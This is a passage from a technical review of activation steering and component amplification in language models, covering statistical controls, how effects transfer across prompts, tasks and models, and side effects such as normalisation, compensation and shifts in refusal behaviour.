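All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Because of them, the real vector failed a test that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance (p = 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01). They accept that result but interpret it as a failure to show that the effect is specific, not as evidence that it isn't. The real vector also failed against all three kinds of control in a stricter test based on the questions where it worked worst.

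Such failures would be meaningless if nothing could pass the test, so the team ran a similar test on a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, an effect that should be easy to distinguish from chance. The vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it failed in both under a slightly weaker assumption about the shuffling.

The number of controls limits how low the p-value can go. An early version used 100 controls of each kind. After correcting for three comparisons, the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have met the threshold of 0.01. With 320 of each kind, it was 0.009.

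A control group of random neurons from the same layer may include near-duplicates of the chosen neurons, which would hide a real effect. One could check for this by computing the cosine between the change each control makes to the residual stream and the change the chosen neurons make.

These controls don't test whether the behaviour has been labelled correctly. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models, each with two scoring methods. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three it also lowered that score when the user was right, which looks more like contradicting the user than correcting errors. Paired prompts would also be a useful test for the sycophancy neurons in *Perturbation Probing*, since doubling them could also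 have made the model object to true premises.

### Comparing with a prompt

Comparing amplification with a plain prompt shows whether it is worth the trouble, though it doesn't rule out an explanation of the effect. Yang and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts and eleven measures of side effects. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompt without also causing larger side effects on average. The average weights each measure equally, so someone who cares mainly about one ability could rank the methods differently.

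Steering can look more competitive than it is if it is compared only with a weak prompt. For the main prompt, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept, while a simpler version used one fixed sentence. On 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the written instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11. The fixed sentence raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. The strongest steering method raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48.

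## Whether an effect carries over to other prompts, tasks and models

The steering vectors that Raj froze kept almost all of their average effect on new questions of the same kind. That leaves four separate questions about any intervention:

- whether it works on each prompt or only on average
- whether it works on other tasks
- whether an effect on multiple-choice answers also appears in free text
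- whether it works in other models

### Each prompt, or only the average

Suppose that amplifying a head raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from 52% to 62%, and that some of the questions come with a long document.

| Questions | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 short ones | 400 (50%) | 520 (65%) | 160 | 40 |
| 200 with a document | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) | 10 | 30 |
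| All 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 620 (62%) | 170 | 70 |

Amplifying the head raises the average score by 10 points, but it lowers the score on questions with a document by 10 points. Amplifying it only on short questions would raise the average by 12 points.

Detecting such a group requires enough prompts. With 200, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −16 to −4 points, but with 40 and the same proportions, it would run from about −24 to +4, so the loss could be mistaken for noise. Choosing the groups in advance also helps, because among 20 groups with no real change, one on average will have a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance.

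Amplifying a head can have opposite effects on different prompts, because the head's output varies with the prompt. Suppose direct attribution shows that a head favours the right answer on 80% of prompts and the wrong one on 20%. Ignoring effects through later layers, doubling the head's output pushes the model towards the wrong answer on that 20%.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this kind of variation for steering vectors. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. At seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they recorded

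gap = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

and fitted a straight line to the gap against strength. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it should promote.

The slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Sampling noise in the model's answers can't explain this, because the slopes are computed from logits, not generated text. But a negative slope doesn't always change the answer, since the logit gap may stay on the same side of zero.

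Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter, A or B, marked the behaviour, but many vectors still worked better with one letter than the other. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, how well a vector worked also depended on whether "yes" or "no" showed the behaviour.

Suppose steering adds 1 logit to the gap in favour of the behaviour and also raises A by 1.5 logits relative to B. The gap then rises by 2.5 logits when A marks the behaviour and falls by 0.5 when B does. If each marks it in half of the questions, the average effect is +1 logit, even though the gap falls in half of them. Amplifying a component could have the same effect, and repeating the test with the options swapped would reveal it. In some datasets, however, the answer format explained little of the variation, most of which remains unexplained.

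### Other instructions and other tasks

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors on prompts with an added instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. The behaviours that were easiest to steer without the instruction were mostly still the easiest with it, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, particularly in Qwen, but the correlations don't reflect this because they compare only the order of the behaviours.

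Effects usually carry over less well to a new task than to a new instruction. Less than half of the effect of Raj's sycophancy vectors typically carried over between language research and politics, and the hallucination neurons chosen in one subject were poor detectors in others.

Amplifying a component can fail on a new task in two ways. The component may be inactive there, so amplifying it does nothing, or it may be active for a different reason, so amplifying it strengthens something unintended. Either could produce an average effect near zero, so recording how active the component is on the new task can help distinguish them.

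An expert's effect may carry over less well to a new topic than to a new task. Zhang and colleagues argue that routing follows topic more than behaviour. If so, an expert linked to a behaviour on one topic may rarely run on another, and suppressing it there would have little effect. The planning experts that Wang and colleagues found seem less tied to topic, since many were the same across datasets.

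### From multiple choice to free text

An effect on multiple-choice answers may not appear in free text, as Raj found with the vectors for refusal and hallucination.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering as a way to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of summaries. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and usually tested it on 250 other documents, at strengths from −5 to 5.

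Steering changed the first three in all three kinds of text. Steering alone hardly raised toxicity before the text became incoherent, and the team attributes this to safety training.

The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for a positive tone | 0.27 |
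| Steering at strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.79 |

According to the paper, steering sentiment at strength 1 is at least as effective as prompting, but here it was slightly less effective. Scores also varied widely around the average. If the reported ± values are standard deviations, the standard deviation at strength 1 was 0.5, so many summaries probably stayed negative.

Stronger steering gave more control, but in all the models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially reduced fluency and similarity to reference summaries. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and then repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability. Larger models tolerated higher strengths.

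Prompting barely affected quality. It gave less control than steering in small models but about as much in large ones. Combining prompting with steering worked best at moderate strengths. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone required a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. At high strengths, the combination damaged the text more.

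The team also tried to limit the damage by not steering at tokens where the model's activation was already further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the loss of quality but also weakened the effect. All of these results rely on automatic measures, which the team checked against language-model judges but not human readers.

### Other models

The same layer and neuron number usually don't identify a similar component in another model. Separately trained models arrange their neurons differently, so neuron 512 of layer 8 may respond to digits in one model and to commas in another. The procedure for finding a component can still carry over.

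Related models are a partial exception. Cavus and colleagues selected nine neurons in Gemma 3 using trivia and seven in MedGemma using biomedical questions, and three of these neurons were at the same position in both models. Each model has 348,160 neurons, so this overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The procedure's settings also usually need to change from model to model. Raj's search selected layers about 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The best layer for arithmetic neurons also differed between the models Akhtar and colleagues tested.

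The broadest test is by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They tried three existing methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters:

- **DoLa** compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those read from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen.
- **Function vectors** come from prompts that contain solved examples. The method averages the outputs of the heads that matter most for the task and adds their sum to one layer when the prompt contains no examples.
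- **Task vectors** replace the whole residual vector at one layer with the one from a prompt that contains solved examples.

None of these involves amplifying a component. But function vectors assume that a few attention heads carry out the task, and the same assumption motivates amplifying heads.

DoLa improved accuracy on TruthfulQA in only two of the ten models tested. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the only model family that DoLa's developers had reported on, and it also rose in Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including a drop from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers. But in the models examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to jump at the same layer, so comparing them with earlier layers does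 little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

For the other two methods, the team used 11 word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating. They compared each model's accuracy under these methods with its accuracy when the prompt contained five solved examples. The table gives the share of all model–task combinations that passed each level.

| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% |
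|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% |

Even the scores in the middle row are too high. For each combination, the team took the highest score over every layer, eight numbers of heads and eight strengths, which is about 2,000 settings in a model with 32 layers. Each score came from only 50 word pairs, so some of the highest scores are partly due to chance.

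The assumption that a few heads are enough also failed in some cases. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating into English generally took fewer heads than translating out of it. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design choices but found no clear explanation for the differences.

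Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), though they compared only these two models and built a new vector for each. This seems to contradict Da Silva and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. The same behaviours can be easiest to steer in two models that need different layers and strengths, and the two studies tested different methods on different tasks.

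### The component types compared

The table gives examples for each type of component, with steering vectors for comparison.

| Component | Where an effect held | Where it failed or shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Doubling sycophancy neurons helped correct false premises in new prompts (Qwen3-4B) | Scaling hallucination neurons barely changed the rate of wrong answers (three models of up to 8 billion parameters) |
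| Attention heads | Reversing a memory head worked on most of 62,992 prompts from one template (Pythia-1.4B) | The same change produced more invalid answers on facts from other domains (Pythia-1.4B) |
| Experts | Suppressing planning experts shortened reasoning on four benchmarks (four models of 26 to 120 billion parameters) | Promoting topic paths had little or no effect (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite) |
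| Layers | A repeated block chosen on two tests also did well on a public leaderboard (Qwen2-72B) | Routes that had corrected mistakes did worse than the normal order once the answer options were shuffled (Qwen3-8B) |
| Autoencoder features | A bridge feature brought the bridge into unrelated conversations (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Features chosen by their labels mostly failed across 500 concepts (Gemma-2-2B and 9B) |
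| Steering vectors | Average effects held on new questions of the same kind (four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters) | Control of refusal and hallucination didn't fully carry over to free text (the same four models) |

The components can't be ranked from this table because each study used a different test. A test on new prompts from the same template is much easier than one on 500 concepts in free text. Most of the results are also averages, reported without the number of prompts that got worse.

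Of the successful results, the one on experts covers the most varied set of models. The models' routers choose four or eight experts per token from 128 or 256, and one model also has a shared expert. But Wang and colleagues selected the experts separately for each model and benchmark, so their result is good evidence that the procedure carries over and weaker evidence about whether a fixed set of experts would work on a new task.

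### Properties that seem to go with transfer

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the most specific candidate explanations for why steering is unreliable, based on 36 sets of two-option questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated the activations of positive and negative examples. If the differences point in many directions, a single vector can't represent the behaviour well. Changing the wording of the training prompts changed the vectors' directions but made little difference to how well they worked.

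For an attention head, a similar measure would be the share of prompts on which its output favours the intended answer. One can calculate this by direct attribution before amplifying the head, but nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts transfer. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that probes on many heads detect a concept no better than chance, and that steering those heads harms the model without producing the intended change.

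Vectors may also carry over better when the unsteered model already behaves similarly on the old and new prompts. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in their tests, but the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the transfer was only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. If the pattern is real, it is inconvenient, because people often steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't normally show.

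These methods do not work consistently better or worse in larger models. Larger models' summaries stayed coherent at higher strengths, and task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. But rerouting layers helped the larger Qwen3 models much less than the smallest one.

The evidence for all of these properties is thin. Braun's measures come from one model and Tan and colleagues' correlations from two. Both studies used steering vectors on two-option questions. No study has measured such properties first and then checked whether they predict how a fixed gain affects new prompts, tasks and free text.

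## How amplifying one component changes other behaviour

Amplifying a component changes the computation on every input where the component is active, including inputs unrelated to the intended behaviour. This can alter other behaviours in at least five ways, and several can occur at once. Researchers have studied these effects mostly by removing components or adding vectors, so there is less direct evidence about gains above 1.

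### One component with several functions

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1.0 on arithmetic and 0.4 on poetry. Tripling its output adds 2.0u to the residual stream on arithmetic and 0.8u on poetry, where u is the neuron's vector of output weights. No choice of gain avoids the side effect on poetry, because the change there is always 40% of the change on arithmetic. Clamping the activation at 3.0 has larger side effects, since it adds 2.0u on arithmetic, 2.6u on poetry and 3.0u on any text where the neuron is normally at 0.

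Larger components can combine parts that affect behaviour in different ways. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the output of one attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat a single entry at a time. They tested every fourth of its 128 entries on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Changing some entries raised accuracy, while changing others lowered it. Changing entry 84 alone raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for a method that changed the whole head. Adding two harmful entries to a group of four helpful ones reduced the benefit.

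On a question whose answer was "yes", strengthening entry 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. The change may correct a bias towards "no" without improving the model's reading. Amplifying the whole head would strengthen its harmful entries along with its helpful ones.

The same team listed only the highest-scoring entries for each of seven tasks, found that the lists hardly overlapped, and took this as a sign of specialisation. But an entry that ranks first for arithmetic and thousandth for common sense would appear only on the arithmetic list, and amplifying it could still affect both tasks. Amplifying arithmetic neurons in GPT-2 made its poetry less fluent, perhaps because some of those neurons also contribute to writing poetry, although there could be other causes.

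### Normalisation shrinks everything else

Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length, so a component can take up more of that length only if the rest takes up less. If a component of length c is at right angles to the rest of the vector, which has length r, then after a gain g

share of the rest = r / √(r² + g²c²)

Take a vector of length 10 that includes a component of length 2. The rest has a length of √96, or about 9.8.

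| Gain | Length before normalisation | Rest, as a share of the length | Component, as a share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 98% | 20% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 93% | 38% |
| 5 | 14.0 | 70% | 71% |
| 10 | 22.3 | 44% | 90% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the component pointed in the same direction as the rest, the total length at a gain of 5 would be 18 instead of 14, and the rest would shrink more.

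At the final normalisation, this makes the model less certain about choices that the component doesn't affect. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens and everything else favours one of them by 2 logits, a gain of 5 multiplies that gap by 10/14, reducing it to 1.4 logits. The favoured token's probability then falls from 88% to 81%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the text more random, has the same kind of effect.

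Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect on a single logit:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · (original logit) + (S/S′) · (change in the component's own term)

S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the intervention, and both are proportional to the length of the residual stream. If the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the component supplies 1, a gain of 5 raises the logit to 14. Normalisation then multiplies the logits by S/S′, which is 10/14 in this example. The right answer returns to 10, and a competing token that started at 8 without help from the component falls to 5.7. The gap grows from 2 to 4.3, instead of to the 6 it would reach without this rescaling.

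Their experiments covered only removal, which usually has the opposite effect. When they replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on unrelated text, the scaling factor fell on 91% of the tokens where the head had mattered most, which enlarged the contributions of everything else.

Normalisation shrinks the other components' contributions more when the amplified component's contribution is larger. If a neuron contributes a vector of length 0.1 to a total of length 10, a gain of 5 shrinks the rest by only about 0.1%. Normalisation is therefore a bigger concern for whole layers, strong clamps and very high gains than for moderate gains on a few neurons.

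### Unfamiliar inputs to later layers

Training fits each layer to the inputs that the layers before it normally produce. Doubling a neuron's activation from 0.4 to 0.8 may keep it within its usual range, but tripling it from 1.0 to 3.0 may not. Even a value within that range can form an unusual combination with the other activations, because components that normally rise together no longer do.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B tend to write partly opposing vectors. The team scaled one layer's contribution by gains from 0 to 2 and computed the cosine between that contribution and the next layer's output. The opposition grew almost linearly with the gain. It began to weaken at higher gains, which the paper gives as above 2 in one place and above 3 in another.

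How the next layer responds to a small gain may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to a large one. This fits the earlier finding that failed routes through repeated layers tended to produce unusual final vectors. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured vectors, not task performance, so their results don't show how much an unfamiliar input harms other behaviours.

### Compensation by other components

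When researchers remove a component, later components often change their output in a way that restores part of what the model lost. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Rushing and Nanda measured it for individual heads as

compensation = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the removed head's own term)

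If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Researchers found such compensation in several model families. It varied greatly from token to token and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the contribution that was removed. They attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to normalisation.

Results from removing a component don't necessarily apply to amplifying it. A backup component that becomes active only when another is missing would stay inactive when that other component is doubled. But a component that always counteracts another in proportion to the other's strength would counteract it more.

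Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that much of the compensation comes from counterweights. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect they measured. The team moved these neurons gradually from their normal activation towards their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict:

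support = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the core's normal activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite activation. The constant "own" is the component's support at the halfway point, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two values in between. A backup that switched on at some point would have produced a bend. The 81 components were selected because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

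Amplifying the core's signal would mean setting λ above 1, which the team didn't test. If the response stayed linear, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −1.5 would go from −0.5 at normal strength (λ = 1) to −2 at λ = 2. It may not stay linear, though, since the response levelled off beyond λ = −1 in the other direction.

A gain also differs from an increase in λ. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral midpoint is 2. Doubling the activations gives 6 and 2. The true statement is now four times as far from the midpoint as before (λ = 4), but the false one is at the midpoint (λ = 0). The gain could therefore push the model towards "true" on every statement.

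In experiments by Patrawala and colleagues, the next layer opposed a doubled contribution more than a normal one. They found the same pattern of opposition in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They suggest it may explain why features in Claude 3 Sonnet had to be amplified so strongly to change the output, although they didn't test this.

Compensation can also change what an amplified component contributes. The same team estimated how a layer responds to small changes in different directions of the previous layer's output. In the directions that mattered most, the responses clustered around −1, which means the layer cancels the change, and 0.5, which means it adds half as much again. Doubling a layer's output would therefore increase its contribution in the second kind of direction but not in the first. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates were accurate to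 about 5% only when the layer's contribution changed by less than a tenth.

Changing a head's attention can also leave its output the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. Removing one token's attention score moves the weight to the other token, so the output stays the same. Increasing one token's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would also make no difference.

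More recent work on compensation still focuses on removing components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), for example, measures how the remaining heads and feed-forward blocks make up for heads removed from GPT-2 XL. For amplification, the main risk is that compensation cancels the intended effect but not the side effects. Raising the gain to recover the intended effect would then make the side effects larger.

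### Generated text feeds back

Each token a model generates becomes part of its next input, so a small change early in a response can affect everything after it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of switching to an unwanted style, and keeps to that style once it starts. Over 500 tokens, this happens in 39% of responses. If amplification raises the chance per token to 0.3%, it happens in 78%. A test that measures only the next token would detect a change of just 0.2 percentage points.

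How much the change grows depends on whether the text reinforces it. The text did so when Athmaram and colleagues steered a model towards clock times, but mostly did not when Wang and colleagues suppressed planning experts.

Two tests can separate the direct effect of amplification from feedback, in which earlier changes to a response affect what the model writes next. The first compares the probabilities that the original and amplified models assign to each token of a text written by the original. The second compares the responses each model writes on its own. If the difference is much larger in the second test, feedback is probably responsible for the increase.

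### Whether a smaller target does less damage

Amplifying fewer components leaves more of the model unchanged, but each one may need a higher gain. For example, ten neurons might each write a vector of length 1, all roughly at right angles to one another, and the aim might be to raise the right answer's logit by 1.

| Source of the behaviour | Amplifying one contributing neuron | Amplifying all ten |
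|---|---|---|
| One neuron contributes 1 logit and the others nothing | Gain of 2, total change of length 1 | Gain of 2, total change of length 3.2 |
| Each neuron contributes 0.1 logits | Gain of 11, total change of length 10 | Gain of 2, total change of length 3.2 |

The smaller target causes less disturbance if the behaviour comes from one neuron, and more if it comes from all ten.

Feng and colleagues report the strongest results in favour of small targets. Their method, AUSteer, compares activations on correct and incorrect answers, picks the entries that differ most consistently, and multiplies each by a gain. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of common sense and mathematics, using the better of AUSteer's two versions for each model.

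| Model | Unmodified | Best method that changes whole blocks or heads | AUSteer, at most 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% |

The choice of entries matters, since random ones gave only 79.1% in Gemma. The number of entries also matters. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama's accuracy fell from 82.8% with fewer than 100 entries to 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, which was the same as without steering. With 10,000, it was 70.4%.

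However, these small interventions were also very strong. AUSteer's settings correspond to gains of roughly 5 to 100 on entries that were higher for correct answers, and large negative gains on the others. At a gain of 50, an entry that makes up only 2% of a vector's length would shrink everything else about as much as in the normalisation example.

The COPA results also don't isolate the effect of the number of entries, because each larger group adds entries that the method ranked lower. The scores for the largest groups could have stayed near the original because the best strength for them was close to zero. Most importantly, the experiments measured the tasks the method was meant to improve, so they provide little evidence about damage to other abilities.

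Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, did test unrelated abilities. Their method starts with a steering vector v and changes the weights of individual heads and neurons so that

new output = old output + (g − 1) · (the part of the old output along v)

This method scales one part of a component's output and leaves the rest unchanged, so it could reduce the problem of components with several functions. It edits only components whose average output points clearly along or against the direction v. It strengthens those that point along v and weakens those that point against it, with larger edits for closer alignment.

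At equal performance on other benchmarks, the edits beat the strongest steering baseline by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The team tested each aim on two models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The other benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and common sense for safety and truthfulness, and accuracy on mathematics, science and programming for reasoning length.

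This is better evidence that component-level changes can do less damage, but their smaller size may not be the reason. The edits scale each component's existing output, while the baselines add or compute a shift in activations. A more direct test of size would be to amplify 10, 100 and 1,000 components, adjust the gains to produce the same intended effect, and compare how much performance drops on unrelated tasks.

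Sun and colleagues found that the best settings for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shortening reasoning changed many neurons across many layers. Two baselines that steered a single layer barely shortened the reasoning. This suggests that some behaviours need a broad intervention, although it doesn't prove that the edited components normally control those behaviours.

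Similarly, one of the function vectors for naming capitals in Mistral 7B had no effect until it included 128 heads. In the models with two core neurons for true-or-false judgements, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing one neuron affected later components less than changing both. When the changes were small, the effect of changing both exceeded the sum of the separate effects. The researchers attribute this to the unchanged neuron still carrying part of the signal.

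## Measuring and forecasting side effects

Developers who check an intervention only with MMLU and a set of harmful requests don't learn whether it also made the model vaguer, chattier or less likely to ask questions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects more systematically. They steered dozens of behaviours one at a time, scored 67 behaviours after each change, and then tried to predict the results without steering the model.

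### How the study worked

The 67 behaviours range from coding habits, such as writing tests, to safety behaviours, such as refusing borderline requests. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the team followed these steps:

1. Build a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. All the vectors act at the same layer near the middle of the model.
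2. Find the widest range of strengths that leaves the text coherent, using limits on perplexity and repetition.
3. Steer at five evenly spaced strengths within that range, generating four responses per prompt at each strength. The prompts come in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
4. Have a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, score every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
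5. Keep a behaviour as a source only if steering moved its own score in the intended direction. This left 52 sources in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The other behaviours still count as targets, so the team measured side effects on them too.

The prompts need to be varied because a change in behaviour is visible only on prompts that could elicit that behaviour. If every prompt asked for a recipe, a model could become much more likely to refuse other requests without anyone noticing.

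The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. Building the matrix took about 128,000 responses per model.

### Computing one cell

In this example, the source is initiative (offering suggestions nobody asked for) and the target is brevity. Below are invented values for the judge's average brevity scores on one prompt.

| Strength | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
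|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity score | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The team fits a straight line to the scores. Because these strengths average zero, its slope is

(sum of strength × score) / (sum of strength²) = −0.018 / 0.001 = −18

The cell is the average of these slopes over all 96 prompts. Sources have different ranges of strength, so the team multiplies the average slope by the width of the source's range to make cells comparable. Here the width is 0.04, so an average slope of −13 would give a change of −0.52 points from one end of the range to the other.

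To test whether a cell differs from zero, the team divides the average slope by its standard error. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 40, this gives

−13 / (40 / √96) ≈ −3.2

A value that far from zero would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. But each Gemma matrix has 3,432 cells to test, and about 172 of them would pass an ordinary 5% threshold even if steering had no side effects. The team therefore used a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant cells below 5%.

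### What the matrix shows

Between 33% and 50% of the cells were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects on average for each steered behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

Most of the effects were small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points from the most negative steering strength to the most positive. Steering in only one direction from the unsteered model would produce about half that effect if the response is linear. Effects larger than half a point made up 7% of the significant effects in Gemma-3-4B (roughly 2% of all cells tested) and 22% to 23% in the other two models (roughly 11% of all cells tested).

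The pattern of effects was fairly reproducible. When the team built a separate matrix from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. In a small control experiment, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the strength calibrated for steering.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It ranges from short, punchy answers to responses in which the model shows more initiative, gives more examples and builds up its explanations in stages. Many sources move the model along this range, so their side effects are similar. Response length explained at most 19% of the variation, which suggests that the content changes as well as the word count.

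Checking whether an intervention makes answers more elaborate would therefore reveal much of its total effect, but it would be a poor safety test. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects came mostly from something other than this pattern, as did most of the effect on the core safety behaviours in the Gemma models.

All of these figures depend on the judge. A second judge model from another family agreed closely with its scores (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the check against human ratings was weaker. One member of the team rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, and agreement met the team's threshold for only four behaviours. A measured effect on "initiative" therefore reflects what the judge counts as initiative, which may not match what a person would notice.

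### Why symmetric scores fail

A common shortcut is to compare steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering towards one should also produce more of the other. The usual measure, the cosine, has the same value whichever vector comes first:

cos(v₁, v₂) = cos(v₂, v₁)

The measured effects often lack this symmetry. Among the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test confirmed 174 of the 182 such pairs that had enough data.

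Suppose steering A raises B by 0.4 points, while steering B lowers A by 0.3. Any symmetric score makes the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one of the two signs wrong. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is +0.05, which is off by 0.35 in both cases.

Asymmetry doesn't fully explain why cosines did so badly. A symmetric score that was otherwise perfect would get one sign wrong in each opposite-signed pair and none elsewhere, so it would still get the sign right for 87% to 91% of the effects in two-way pairs. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The cosines of Raj's steering vectors also barely predicted the size of side effects.

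### Similarity to a refusal direction

In one version of this shortcut, developers check whether a new steering vector is safe by comparing it with a direction that controls refusals. If the similarity is low, they assume the vector is safe.

The check works only if vectors pointing along the refusal direction increase refusals and vectors pointing against it reduce them. Ong and colleagues found no sign of this in three models, where the correlations between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The upper ends of the 95% intervals ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, which rules out the moderate positive correlation that a useful check would need.

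By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering vectors made harmful answers less common when they pointed along the refusal direction and more common when they pointed against it. The study tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on 100 harmful requests, in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. In five of the models, the correlation between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and the rate of harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

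The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Li and colleagues used far fewer vectors (about nine per model, judging by one of their p-values), and a few extreme ones can produce a high correlation. They reported the correlations for a type of attack prompt where the effect was clearest. They chose their refusal direction for how well it controlled refusals, while Ong and colleagues used an ordinary steering vector for strictness in refusing and measured its effect on mostly harmless prompts.

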